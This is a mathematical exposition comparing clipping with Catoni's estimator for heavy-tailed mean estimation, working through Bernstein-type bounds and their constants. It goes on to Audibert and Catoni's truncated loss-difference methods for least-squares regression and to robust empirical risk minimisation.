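Catoni's proof needs a function psi with a particular shape. A simpler approach is to *clip* the losses at a level B. Losses between −B and B stay the same, those above B become B, and those below −B become −B. Clipped losses are bounded, so the textbook inequalities for bounded variables apply. Clipping achieves the same rate as Catoni's estimator but with a larger constant, and most of the difference in constants comes from the proof.

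### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Throughout, L stands for log(1/delta). Let W be a variable with mean zero and |W| ≤ a. Between −a and a the exponential curve lies below its chord, so exp(tW) ≤ cosh(ta) + (W/a) sinh(ta). Taking expectations removes the last term. Since (2k)! ≥ 2ᵏ k!, comparing Taylor series term by term gives

E[exp(tW)] ≤ cosh(ta) ≤ exp(t²a²/2).

The Chernoff method then shows that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the average of n independent copies of W is at most a × sqrt(2L/n). This is *Hoeffding's inequality*, and the same bound holds for any centred variable in an interval of width 2a. The bound depends on W only through its range, so it is the same for a variable that is almost always zero as for one that equals −a or a with equal probability.

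*Bernstein's inequality* also uses the variance v, and needs only an upper limit W ≤ b. A short proof appears in *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026). For any y with 0 ≤ y < 3 and every x ≤ y,

exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/(2(1 − y/3)).

For negative x this follows from exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2. For positive x, we use k! ≥ 2 × 3ᵏ⁻², which bounds the series from x²/2 onwards by the geometric series (x²/2)(1 + x/3 + x²/9 + …). Now put x = tW and y = tb, take expectations and use 1 + z ≤ exp(z):

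E[exp(tW)] ≤ exp(t²v/(2(1 − tb/3))) for 0 ≤ t < 3/b.

By the Chernoff method, the average is at most tv/(2(1 − tb/3)) + L/(nt) with probability at least 1 − delta. Writing 1/t as q + b/3 turns this into v/(2q) + qL/n + bL/(3n), and the best q is sqrt(vn/(2L)). Hence

average of W ≤ sqrt(2vL/n) + bL/(3n).

The *variance term*, sqrt(2vL/n), is what Gaussian data would give. The *range term*, bL/(3n), shrinks like 1/n for fixed b, so b can grow in proportion to sqrt(n) without changing the order of the error. Choosing t = u/(v + bu/3) instead shows that the average reaches u with probability at most exp(−nu²/(2v + 2bu/3)).

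The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) compares Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities on variables that equal −1 or 1 with probability p/2 each and are otherwise 0. With n = 1,000 variables and p = 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the sum is 30 or more away from zero is 1.28, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Bernstein's bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

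### The error of a clipped average

Let Y be the clipped version of a loss X with mean m and raw second moment m2. Since Y² ≤ X², the variance of Y is at most m2, and Y − E[Y] never exceeds 2B. By Bernstein's inequality, the average of the clipped losses exceeds E[Y] by at most

sqrt(2 m2 L/n) + 2BL/(3n)

with probability at least 1 − delta, and the same holds below E[Y].

Clipping also shifts the mean. A loss x loses the amount (|x| − B)₊, meaning |x| − B if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Because (|x| − 2B)² is never negative, x² is at least 4B|x| − 4B², and therefore

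(|x| − B)₊ ≤ x²/(4B).

So the bias |E[Y] − m| is at most m2/(4B). Adding it to the fluctuation bounds the total error by

sqrt(2 m2 L/n) + 2BL/(3n) + m2/(4B).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, at B = sqrt(3n × m2/(8L)). The total is then (sqrt(2) + 2/sqrt(6)) × sqrt(m2 L/n), or about 2.23 × sqrt(m2 L/n), compared with 1.41 × sqrt(m2 L/n) for the logarithmic envelope. For n = 1,000, m2 = 1 and delta = 10⁻⁶, the clipping level is 5.2 and the error bound is 0.262, compared with 0.166 for the envelope. Clipping needs about 2.5 times as many observations for this bound to match the envelope's guarantee.

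We can easily remove some of the excess by applying the inequality for exp(x) to tY itself, without subtracting E[Y] first. The relevant upper limit is then B instead of 2B. The variance term keeps the raw second moment, which we already used. The range term drops to BL/(3n) and the constant to 1.99. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses this version of Bernstein's inequality.

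The bound tightens further when the losses are non-negative. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the bound on downward fluctuations has no range term. The bias only lowers the estimate, so the range term and the bias affect opposite sides of the error, and balancing them gives a constant of about 1.70.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker bound here. The clipped loss has range 2B, so the total becomes B × sqrt(2L/n) + m2/(4B), and the best B yields sqrt(m2) × (2L/n)^(1/4). This is 0.41 in the example. With a million observations it is 0.073, whereas Bernstein's inequality gives 0.0083. Hoeffding's deviation term is proportional to the full range at every n, so the best B is only 1.2 standard deviations in the example and 6.9 with a million observations, which makes the bias large. If we assume only that the variance is finite, clipping reaches the 1/sqrt(n) rate only when the proof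 uses the variance.

### Why the envelope has the smaller constant

With 1/t = q + B/3, the improved Bernstein bound before optimisation is

m2/(2q) + qL/n + BL/(3n) + m2/(4B).

The first two terms are the complete bound from the logarithmic envelope, with q in place of the truncation scale s. The Bernstein route adds the other two terms.

The clipping bound is looser because it uses the second moment twice, once for bias and once for variance. For nonzero x, the bias bound (|x| − B)₊ ≤ x²/(4B) is an equality only at |x| = 2B. Clipping reduces a loss of 2B to B, so it contributes only a quarter of its square to the second moment of Y. The variance bound Y² ≤ X² is exact only for losses within ±B, which cause no bias. No nonzero loss makes both bounds exact, but the total adds their worst cases. The envelope avoids this by comparing exp(psi(X/s)) directly with a polynomial in X. The exponential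 moment already accounts for any drop in the mean of psi caused by truncation, so the single term m2/(2s) covers both bias and variance.

The one-step proof also works for clipping. Holland notes in passing that a clipped identity of Huber's type satisfies a looser envelope, with x² where Catoni has x²/2. If B = s, the proof then gives an error of at most m2/s + sL/n, which is 2 × sqrt(m2 L/n) at the best s. Clipping earlier relative to s helps. With B = 0.54s, the inequality

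exp(clipped u) ≤ 1 + u + 0.604u²

holds for every real u = x/s, where "clipped u" means u clipped at ±0.54. To check it for positive u, it is enough to look at u = 0.54. For negative u the tightest point is near −0.83. By symmetry the same holds with −u, and the constant becomes 2 × sqrt(0.604), about 1.55. So replacing Catoni's psi with plain clipping costs at most 10 percent, and the rest of the gap between 1.41 and 2.23 comes from treating bias and fluctuation separately.

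| Estimator and proof | Constant before sqrt(m2 L/n) | Bound for n = 1,000, m2 = 1, delta = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Catoni's psi, envelope | 1.41 | 0.166 |
| clipping, one-step proof | 1.55 | 0.183 |
| clipping, Bernstein, range B | 1.99 | 0.234 |
| clipping, Bernstein, range 2B | 2.23 | 0.262 |
| clipping, Hoeffding | none (slower rate) | 0.408 |
| discarding large values, Bubeck and colleagues | 4 | 0.470 |

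### The same split for a smooth psi

We can analyse Catoni and Giulini's polynomial psi in two steps as well. Let Y = s × psi(X/s). Its values lie within ±0.943s, and its variance is at most m2 because |Y| ≤ |X|. Truncation reduces |x| by exactly |x|³/(6s²) when |x| is at most sqrt(2) × s. Beyond that point it reduces |x| by |x| − 0.943s, which adds a tail term to the bias. Holland's formula for the bias, E[X³]/(6s²), omits this term and is exact only if no loss exceeds sqrt(2) × s in size. The reduction beyond sqrt(2) × s is also at most |x|³/(6s²), so the whole bias is at most E|X|³/(6s²) if the third absolute moment is finite.

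If only the second moment is finite, that bound may be infinite. The amount removed is still at most x²/(4 × 0.943s), which is the bound for plain clipping at B = 0.943s. Bernstein's inequality then gives a constant of 2.23 again, or 1.99 with the smaller range term, so the smoothness of psi brings no benefit in this analysis. The envelope proof gives a constant of 1.41 for the same estimator.

The two-step proof is much more competitive when X has a finite third absolute moment. At the best s, the range term and the bias then add up to about 0.48 × (E|X|³)^(1/3) × (L/n)^(2/3), which shrinks faster than the variance term as n grows. For standard Gaussian data and delta = 10⁻⁶, the effective constant is 1.69 at n = 1,000 and 1.50 at n = 1,000,000. Plain clipping does equally well, since its error bound (|x| − B)₊ ≤ 4|x|³/(27B²) is the same when B = 0.943s.

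Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) carry out this calculation in *Clipped or Unclipped?* for the noisy gradients used to train a model, assuming a finite moment of order p ≥ 2. Their bound has the same three parts, and at the best threshold the range and bias terms are of order (L/n)^(1−1/p). For p > 2, the ordinary and clipped averages have the same leading term, but the correction grows like delta^(−1/p) for the ordinary average and like a power of L for the clipped one. Clipping therefore helps mainly when the sample is small or the required confidence is high. At p = 2, clipping improves the leading term.

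### Published versions and their uses

Bubeck and colleagues study *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. The agent needs an upper confidence limit for each option, and the usual limits fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Bubeck and colleagues set values above a threshold to zero instead of clipping them, which raises the bias bound from m2/(4B) to m2/B. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, find the same factor of four between two truncations used in PAC-Bayes bounds. The threshold in the bandit paper grows roughly as the square root of the observation's index. The three terms then add up to at most 2 + sqrt(2) + 1/3, or about 3.75, which Bubeck and colleagues round up to 4.

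The constant matters less than the rate for their purpose. The total shortfall against always choosing the best option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds n, as it does for light-tailed rewards. But the constant is squared in their bound. An option whose mean reward is Delta below the best contributes 32 × m2 × log(n)/Delta, and an error constant of sqrt(2) would reduce the 32 to 4.

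Both B and the guarantee above require a bound on m2, but choosing cutoffs by rank, for either clipping or trimming, does not. In the bound for Lugosi and Mendelson's split-sample trimmed mean, the bias accounts for 6 of the constant of 9 and the fluctuation for 3. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) discard the k smallest and k largest values without splitting the sample. Given the two cutoffs, the values between them are independent and bounded, so Bernstein's inequality applies. For n = 1,000, unit variance and a total failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, their general theorem requires discarding 15 values at each end and guarantees an error of at most about 2.0, twelve times Catoni's bound. If a moment of order above 2 is finite, they bring the constant close to the optimum, but only for very large samples.

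These large constants again come more from the proofs than from the estimators. Devroye and colleagues reach a constant of sqrt(2) in the limit with a data-driven truncation, assuming bounded kurtosis. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) groups trimming, clipping at ranks and an estimator by Lee and Valiant into one family that gives less weight to points far from a preliminary centre. Lee and Valiant's estimator attains sqrt(2) asymptotically assuming only finite variance, and it doesn't require the variance as an input.

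Computing an error bound from the data is harder than getting a good estimate. The *empirical Bernstein inequality* replaces the variance with a sample estimate. For variables in [0, 1], *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it with log(2/delta) in place of L and a range term of 7 log(2/delta)/(3(n − 1)), about seven times the usual one. Applied to clipped losses, it bounds their fluctuation without requiring m2. It can't bound the bias from clipping, because the sample may contain no losses from the part of the tail that causes it. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) chooses the threshold from half the data, which makes the constant slightly larger, but the unknown moment still appears in the general error bound.

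Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, close this gap for bandits with an extra assumption. They require that the part of the mean contributed by a rare event of probability *p* be at most *a* times the standard error of a sample of size 1/*p*. The spread of the retained values then limits the bias as well as the fluctuation. Their confidence limit adds three widths for fluctuation and 3*a* widths for the missing mean, and *a* has to come from outside the data.

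Simple clipping is good enough when a bound on m2 is available and the aim is the right dependence on n and delta, or when a finite third moment makes the bias negligible. It is less suitable when the numerical value of the guarantee matters and observations are expensive. In either case, the threshold B has to grow with the sample size, because a fixed threshold leaves a bias that more data does not remove. Suvorikova and colleagues show that in gradient methods with asymmetric noise, this bias can change the point to which the averaged solution converges.

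## Truncated loss differences in least-squares regression (2009–2011)

Jean-Yves Audibert and Catoni released the regression work behind Catoni's estimator of the mean in February 2009, before the estimator appeared. Their preprint, *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation*, studies how to predict one quantity from several others when the errors may be heavy-tailed. Its main method is to truncate the difference between two predictors' losses.

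### Matching the best linear predictor

Suppose the insurer predicts a bill Y from d numbers that it computes for each member, phi₁(X), …, phi_d(X), such as age or last year's bill. A *linear predictor* is a weighted sum h(X) = theta₁ × phi₁(X) + … + theta_d × phi_d(X), with weights from a closed convex set. Let h* be the predictor in this class with the smallest risk R(h) = E[(Y − h(X))²], and write e(h) = R(h) − R(h*) for the excess risk. Audibert and Catoni want a procedure whose predictor ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − eps,

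e(ĥ) ≤ constant × (d + log(1/eps))/n.

In general, no procedure can improve on the rate d/n. The expected output need not be linear in the phi's, since h* only has to be the best linear predictor. The closest earlier result, derived from work by Birgé and Massart, has an extra factor of up to log(n/d) and requires the output to have exponential moments.

Mean estimation is least-squares regression with d = 1 and phi₁ = 1. A predictor is then a single number theta with excess risk (theta − m)², and least squares returns the ordinary average. Catoni's estimator has an excess risk of about 2v log(1/eps)/n, while the average can have one of about v/(2n × eps). Finite variance alone therefore does not guarantee that ordinary least squares has an excess risk of order log(1/eps)/n.

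Least squares does better at moderate confidence. The companion paper, *Robust Linear Least Squares Regression* (Audibert and Catoni, 2011), shows that it reaches the rate d/n in the limit under weak moment conditions, though the sample size this takes can be arbitrarily large. The paper also proves a finite-sample guarantee for eps down to 2/n, which is roughly where the average of one variable starts to become unreliable. That guarantee depends on B, the largest value that h(x)²/E[h(X)²] can take for a linear h. B is always at least d, even for the Fourier basis, where the paper describes it as a constant. This is because, for orthonormal phi_j, the largest ratio at x is the sum of the phi_j(x)², which has mean d. With d = 10, the paper's condition on n therefore requires more than 38 million observations.

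### Why the difference and not each loss

For two predictors h and g, the squares of Y cancel:

(Y − h)² − (Y − g)² = 2(g − h)(Y − (g + h)/2).

The difference between two squared losses grows only like Y, while each loss grows like Y². For a member with a bill of $150,467, two predictors that assign $7,300 and $8,000 to everybody have losses of 20.5 and 20.3 billion. The difference is 0.2 billion, about a hundredth of either loss. If predictions differ by a bounded amount, the difference in losses has finite variance whenever Y does, whereas a single squared loss has finite variance only if Y has a finite fourth moment.

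Truncating the two losses separately and then subtracting would also erase the difference between two very large losses, because a bounded psi is flat for very large inputs and would map both to the same value. Each truncated risk would have its own bias, which does not shrink as h approaches h*, whereas the bias of a truncated difference does, under a condition on its second moment.

### The Bernstein condition

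The *Bernstein condition* requires a constant V such that, for every h in the class,

E[((Y − h(X))² − (Y − h*(X))²)²] ≤ V × e(h).

In words, a predictor that is nearly as good as h* must also have nearly the same loss as h* on most data points.

To see what this buys, compare one fixed h with h*. The variable "loss of h minus loss of h*" has mean e(h) and some raw second moment m2. Let D be its truncated average. The bound for the averaged estimator gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

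e(h) ≤ D + m2/(2s) + s log(1/delta)/n.

If we know only that m2 ≤ M, the best s yields e(h) ≤ D + sqrt(2M log(1/delta)/n). Under the Bernstein condition m2 is at most V × e(h), so the bias is at most a fraction of the quantity we are trying to bound. With s = V that fraction is one half, and moving it to the left side gives

e(h) ≤ 2D + 2V log(1/delta)/n.

If the data favour h, so that D ≤ 0, the excess risk of h is at most the last term. For M = V = 9, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.01, that term is 0.0083, whereas the bound without the condition is 0.091.

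The scale s = V does not grow with n, unlike the scale for estimating the mean of one variable, because the bias shrinks as h approaches h*, even with s fixed.

Least squares satisfies the condition under two assumptions: no two predictors in the class differ by more than H at any x, and E[(Y − h*(X))² | X = x] is at most sigma² for every x. To check this, write the loss difference as (h* − h)(2(Y − h*) + (h* − h)). Squaring it and averaging over Y for a fixed X gives at most

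(h* − h)² × (2 sigma + |h* − h|)² ≤ (2 sigma + H)² × (h* − h)².

We still need to show that E[(h − h*)²] ≤ e(h). The class is convex, so it contains h* + t(h − h*) for every t between 0 and 1. The excess risk at this point is t² × E[(h − h*)²] + bt for some number b. Since this can't be negative for any such t, b ≥ 0. Setting t = 1 then gives e(h) = E[(h − h*)²] + b ≥ E[(h − h*)²]. So V = (2 sigma + H)².

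Only a conditional second moment of Y enters this argument. Nothing prevents the losses themselves from having infinite variance.

### Comparing every predictor with every other

The insurer can't compute D because it doesn't know h*. Without truncation this would not matter. The loss differences between h and h* would sum to the total loss of h minus the total loss of h*, and the latter is the same for every h, so it cancels when we normalize a Gibbs posterior. When we apply psi to each difference, the sum no longer splits this way, and a posterior built on comparisons with h* would depend on h*.

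Audibert and Catoni therefore compare each predictor with all the others. They take the lower edge of the logarithmic envelope,

T(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2),

and for data point i put Wᵢ(h, g) = ((Yᵢ − h(Xᵢ))² − (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))²)/s, which is positive when h does worse than g. Let S(h, g) be the sum of T(Wᵢ(h, g)) over the data. With a uniform prior nu on the class, the score of h is

A(h) = log ∫ exp(S(h, g)) dnu(g),

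a soft version of the largest margin by which any g beats h. The posterior rho has density exp(−A(h))/Z with respect to nu, where Z = ∫ exp(−A) dnu, and the procedure draws ĥ from rho. For very large s, T(x) is close to x and rho is close to the ordinary Gibbs posterior.

T seems an odd choice at first because it is not monotone. It returns to zero at x = 2 and is negative beyond, so a data point on which h loses to g by more than 2s counts in favour of h. The proof here, unlike the one for the root-finding estimator, needs only that exp(−T(x)) equals 1 − x + x²/2 and that exp(T(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2. Audibert and Catoni add in the revised preprint, *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2018), that log(1 + x + x²/2) works equally well, and that plain clipping also works, but with worse constants and no real gain in simplicity.

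### Localised priors

A uniform prior introduces a factor of log n into PAC-Bayes bounds for this problem. With n observations, the posterior concentrates on a region with width of order 1/sqrt(n) in each of d directions, so its KL divergence from the prior is about (d/2) log n.

The prior in a PAC-Bayes proof may depend on the unknown data distribution, but not on the sample. Catoni's *localised* priors use this freedom. For b ≥ 0, let nu_b be the distribution whose density against nu is proportional to exp(−b × e(h)). It concentrates around h*, where the posterior should also concentrate. Nobody can compute nu_b, but it appears only in the proof, and the algorithm uses the flat nu.

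Define J(b) = −log ∫ exp(−b × e(h)) dnu. What makes localisation work is that, for a < b,

J(b) − J(a) ≤ d log(b/a).

To prove this, we shrink the class towards h* by the factor z = b/a, which divides volumes by z^d. Since the risk is convex and e(h*) = 0, moving a predictor z times further from h* in the same direction multiplies its excess risk by at least z. Substituting in the integral gives ∫ exp(−a × e) dnu ≤ z^d × ∫ exp(−b × e) dnu, which is the claim. If h* is also the best predictor when the weights are unrestricted, the same move multiplies the excess risk by z², and d becomes d/2 in the bound.

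If a and b are both multiples of n, the difference does not depend on n, whereas J(b) alone grows like (d/2) log n.

### The proof of the bound

Put eta = V/s. Since (u − w)² ≤ 2u² + 2w², the Bernstein condition gives E[W(h, g)²]/2 ≤ (eta/s)(e(h) + e(g)). The two properties of T then yield

E[exp(−S(h, g))] ≤ exp(−(n/s)((1 − eta) e(h) − (1 + eta) e(g))),

E[exp(S(h, g))] ≤ exp((n/s)((1 + eta) e(h) − (1 − eta) e(g))).

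Truncation thus distorts each comparison by at most a fraction eta of the two excess risks. For a number eta′ between 0 and 1 − eta, let a = (n/s)(1 − eta), b = (n/s)(1 + eta) and c = (n/s) eta′.

Write l(h, g) = a × e(h) − b × e(g). The first inequality says that exp(l − S) has expectation at most 1 for every pair. It still does if we average over h from nu_c, and by Jensen's inequality also if we average l − S over g from nu_b inside the exponential. Passing from nu_c to the posterior costs the logarithm of the density ratio, so Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − eps/2 over the data and the draw of ĥ,

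∫ (l − S)(ĥ, g) dnu_b(g) ≤ log(drho/dnu_c)(ĥ) + log(2/eps).

The log ratio equals −A(ĥ) − log Z + c × e(ĥ) − J(c). By the variational formula, A(ĥ) is at least ∫ S(ĥ, g) dnu_b(g) − KL(nu_b, nu), and this divergence equals J(b) − b ∫ e dnu_b. After substitution both S and ∫ e dnu_b drop out, and what remains is

(a − c) e(ĥ) ≤ J(b) − J(c) − log Z + log(2/eps).

For the term −log Z, note that 1/Z is the harmonic mean of exp(A(h)) under the prior. The harmonic mean is a concave function, so E[1/Z] is at most the harmonic mean of E[exp(A(h))]. The second exponential inequality bounds E[exp(A(h))] by exp(b × e(h) − J(a)), and hence E[1/Z] ≤ exp(J(b) − J(a)). Another use of Markov's inequality gives −log Z ≤ J(b) − J(a) + log(2/eps), again with probability at least 1 − eps/2. Altogether

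(n/s)(1 − eta − eta′) e(ĥ) ≤ d log(b/c) + d log(b/a) + 2 log(2/eps).

Setting c = 0 would amount to using the flat prior. J(c) would vanish, J(b) would remain, and the log n would be back.

### The bound in numbers

Audibert and Catoni choose eta = 0.32 and eta′ = 0.18. The two ratios multiply to 14.2, so each dimension costs log 14.2, or 2.66, whatever n is. Dividing by 0.16n/V gives their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − eps,

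e(ĥ) ≤ (2 sigma + H)² × (16.6 d + 12.5 log(2/eps))/n.

The first version of the preprint already had the same constants. If h* is also the best predictor with unrestricted weights, the constant 16.6 becomes 8.3.

For d = 10, n = 10,000, sigma = H = 1 and eps = 0.01, the bound is about 0.21. The factor (2 sigma + H)² is 9, the dimension term is 166 and the confidence term is 66. Lowering eps to 10⁻⁶ raises the bound only to 0.31. With the constant 8.3, the bound is 0.13 at eps = 0.01. Under Gaussian noise, least squares has an average excess risk of about sigma² × d/n, which is 0.001 here. The bound has the right dependence on d, n and eps but is loose by a large constant factor.

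The truncation in this example is very mild. The scale s is 9/0.32, or about 28. Since predictions differ by at most 1, a loss difference can reach s only if Y lies at least 14 standard deviations from the two predictions.

The theorem requires the bound sigma² to hold at every x. Audibert and Catoni use an example with d = 2 to show that bounding the overall variance of Y is not enough. The inputs fall into two regions, and the predictor has one weight for each. Y is 0 in the first region. The second region has probability 1/(2 sqrt(n)), which is 0.005 for n = 10,000, and there Y is about ±14, with a mean of either 1 or −1. The variance of Y is at most 1, but the average of the 50 or so observations from the second region has a standard error of 2, so it is weak evidence for the sign of the mean. Any estimator has an expected excess risk of at least 1/(4 sqrt(n)) for at least one of the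 two possible means. For n = 10,000 this is 0.0025, compared with 0.0002 for d/n.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure is hard to compute. Computing A(h) takes an integral over the whole class for each h, and the posterior requires another integral over h. Audibert and Catoni say in the revised preprint that a good approximation seems impossible with present computers, even for small d. The procedure also needs H and sigma as inputs, and loose values make the bound worse. They defend it as a guide to finding estimators that beat least squares under heavy-tailed noise. They prove that the simpler Gibbs posterior would suffice if the losses have suitable exponential moments. Under heavy tails they believe it fails, for the same reasons as the ordinary average, but they have no proof.

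### A min-max estimator

The first version of the preprint also contained a second procedure, which its authors called easily computable. It compares two weight vectors after averaging over Gaussian noise added to each, and its bound deteriorates when the inputs are strongly correlated. In the companion paper they drop the noise and simplify the formula. For weights theta and theta′, let

D(theta, theta′) = sum over i of psi((loss of theta at i − loss of theta′ at i)/s),

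where psi is now the narrowest influence function. The estimator is the theta for which the maximum of D(theta, theta′) over theta′ is smallest. (The full version adds a ridge penalty on large weights.) No prior or posterior appears in the definition, though the proof still uses PAC-Bayes inequalities, with Gaussian distributions centred at the predictors of interest.

The guarantee is again of order d/n with an additive log(1/eps)/n, and s is again a constant that does not grow with n. In place of H and a conditional variance, it involves three constants similar to the square root of a kurtosis:

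- chi is the largest value of sqrt(E[h(X)⁴]) among linear h with E[h(X)²] = 1.
- kappa is the corresponding ratio for the length of the whole input vector, after rescaling to remove correlations.
- kappa′ is sqrt(E[(Y − h*)⁴])/E[(Y − h*)²], which describes the noise.

This bound assumes that the noise has a finite fourth moment, but a longer version requires only that phi_j(X)² × (Y − h*(X))² have a finite mean for each j. For Gaussian inputs, chi is sqrt(3) and kappa is at most sqrt(3). For a histogram basis with d equal cells and one weight per cell, chi is sqrt(d), so the bound of order d/n applies only when n exceeds a multiple of d². The theorem leaves some numerical constants unspecified, so its bound can't be evaluated numerically, unlike the bound in the theorem for the posterior.

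The exact min-max solution is still hard to find, so Audibert and Catoni offer a heuristic. It starts from the least-squares fit and looks for data points whose loss difference would reach the flat part of psi after a small change in the weights. It refits without them, checks which points are actually on the flat part, and refits again. It continues as long as the new fit does better in the min-max comparison against all earlier ones. This took about fifty times as much computation as a single least-squares fit. The heuristic checks only the fits it has visited, so the theorem does not cover its output.

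### Experiments with four kinds of noise

Audibert and Catoni tested the heuristic on simulated data, with 1,000 training sets per setting. The table shows average excess risks for ten independent Gaussian inputs and n = 1,000.

| Noise | Least squares | Min-max heuristic | Training sets where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| rare large value (probability 0.005), 90% of the variance | 1.03 | 0.23 | 950 |
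| rare large value (probability 0.005), 60% of the variance | 1.02 | 0.90 | 262 |
| heavy-tailed, symmetric | 16.4 | 7.9 | 253 |
| heavy-tailed, asymmetric | 10.7 | 5.9 | 211 |

The heavy-tailed noises have finite moments only up to an order just above 2. In the symmetric case, the heuristic's fit differed from the least-squares fit on 253 training sets. On these, the heuristic reduced the average excess risk from 41 to 7.8 and did better on 242. With Gaussian noise, it almost always returned the least-squares fit unchanged, so it lost little accuracy.

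The heuristic does not always correct a bad least-squares fit. With 200 observations, a trigonometric basis of two functions and symmetric heavy-tailed noise, the average excess risk was 43.9 for least squares and 39.7 for the heuristic, each with a margin of about ±64. These large averages and margins probably come from a single training set with an excess risk above 30,000, on which the heuristic kept the least-squares fit.

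The heuristic ignored between 1 and 150 points, often around 30. It tended to ignore neighbouring points together, and not only those with the largest outputs. Audibert and Catoni attribute the gain to a low signal-to-noise ratio, since a huge output carries more noise than information about the mean. Methods from classical robust statistics did worse in this setting. Minimizing absolute errors gave the poorest results because it estimates a conditional median. Huber's method did well under strong noise but could settle on the wrong function when the noise was weak. The S-estimator, another classical method, nearly always improved on least squares, but by less than the min-max heuristic when the noise was strong.

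### Later work with fewer assumptions

Later authors asked how many of these assumptions are necessary. The algorithm in *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) requires the smallest squared loss to be finite but allows the noise to have unbounded conditional variance. Its other conditions are on the inputs. In the main example, a rescaled squared length of the input vector is at most R², and n must be at least of order R² × log(R) × log(e/delta). R² is at least d and can be much larger, as in the two-region example above, where it is about 200.

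Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, assume nothing about the inputs and require only that E[Y² | X = x] be at most m² for every x. They prove that without such a bound no estimator has a useful guarantee. Using a result by Shamir, they also point out that under these assumptions any procedure returning a linear function has expected excess risk of order m² for some distribution, which is no better than always predicting zero. The estimator therefore has to be non-linear, even though it is compared only with linear predictors.

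The simplest non-linear choice is to fit least squares and clip its predictions at ±m. Mourtada and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk of this predictor is at most 8m²d/(n + 1), but it can still fail with constant probability. In their example, X = 1 and Y = m with probability 1 − 1/n, and otherwise X = sqrt(n) and Y = 0. The best linear predictor has a risk of about m²/2. If the rare point is absent from the sample, which happens about 37 percent of the time, the clipped fit predicts m everywhere and has almost no risk, so its excess risk is about −m²/2. If the rare point occurs four or more times, which happens about 2 percent of the time, the fitted slope is far too small and the excess risk is at least m²/10. The expected excess risk can still be small because the negative values offset the positive ones.

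Audibert and Catoni's theorem is consistent with this. In the example, two linear predictors that differ by m at x = 1 differ by m × sqrt(n) at x = sqrt(n), so H² is of order n and cancels the 1/n in their bound.

To get high confidence, Mourtada and colleagues split the data into three parts. They use the first to replace the clipped linear functions with a finite list, the second to discard every function that another clearly beats, and the third to run a min-max comparison among the midpoints of the remaining functions. The comparisons again use loss differences, but with the median of means in place of psi. With probability at least 1 − delta, the excess risk is at most a constant times m² × (d log(n/d) + log(1/delta))/n. This bound again contains the logarithm that localised priors had removed, and the estimator requires m as an input.

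## Minimising a truncated risk over a class of predictors (2015–2026)

Audibert and Catoni's procedures compare every predictor with every other, which makes them slow, and their guarantees cover only the squared loss. A simpler approach is to compute a robust risk estimate for each predictor and pick the predictor with the smallest estimate. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015) develop the theory of this approach for Catoni's root-finding estimator.

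The loss of predictor h on data point i is ℓᵢ(h), and C(h) is Catoni's estimate of the predictor's risk, computed from these losses at truncation scale s. The predictor ĥ minimizes C(h), and h* minimizes the true risk R(h).

### A finite class

Since C(ĥ) ≤ C(h*), the excess risk satisfies

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ (R(ĥ) − C(ĥ)) + (C(h*) − R(h*)),

so it is at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. Suppose there are K predictors and the variance of the loss is at most v for each. If each estimate fails with probability at most 2 delta/K, the union bound and Catoni's deviation bound give, with probability at least 1 − 2 delta,

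R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ 2 × sqrt(2v log(K/delta)/(n − 2 log(K/delta))).

For K = 100, n = 1,000, v = 1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 0.26. The same argument with ordinary averages and Chebyshev's inequality gives 2.83. If the class has one predictor for each of the 1.7 × 10¹³ ways of choosing 10 variables out of 100, Catoni's estimator gives a bound of 0.54. The truncation scale shrinks as the class grows, from 7.8 standard deviations for 100 predictors to 4.0 for 1.7 × 10¹³, because each estimate has to hold at a higher confidence. The number v must also be large enough for the worst predictor in the class, so one very bad predictor loosens the bound for all the others.

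### Chaining

For an infinite class, log K is infinite, so the union bound has to use the fact that similar predictors have similar losses. A *net* at resolution u is a finite list of predictors that has a member within distance u of every predictor in the class. The *covering number* N(u) is the size of the smallest such net. For predictors with d weights in a ball of radius 1, log N(u) is at most d log(3/u). A union bound over a single net at resolution 1/n therefore replaces log K with at most d log(3n), and the error is of order sqrt(d log(n)/n).

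*Chaining* uses many nets, with resolutions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It approximates a predictor by its neighbour in the coarsest net, then by its neighbour in the next, and adds up the changes in the estimation error. The fine nets contain many predictors, but each step between them is short, so the error changes little. A step at resolution u contributes about u × sqrt(log N(u)/n), and the sum over all steps is about 1/sqrt(n) times the integral of sqrt(log N(u)). Chaining removes the factor log n that appears with a single net. In the example with d weights, the integral from 0 to 1 is 1.42 × sqrt(d) for every n. The single net has sqrt(d log(3n)) instead, which is 2.83 × sqrt(d) for n = 1,000 and 3.86 × sqrt(d) for a million.

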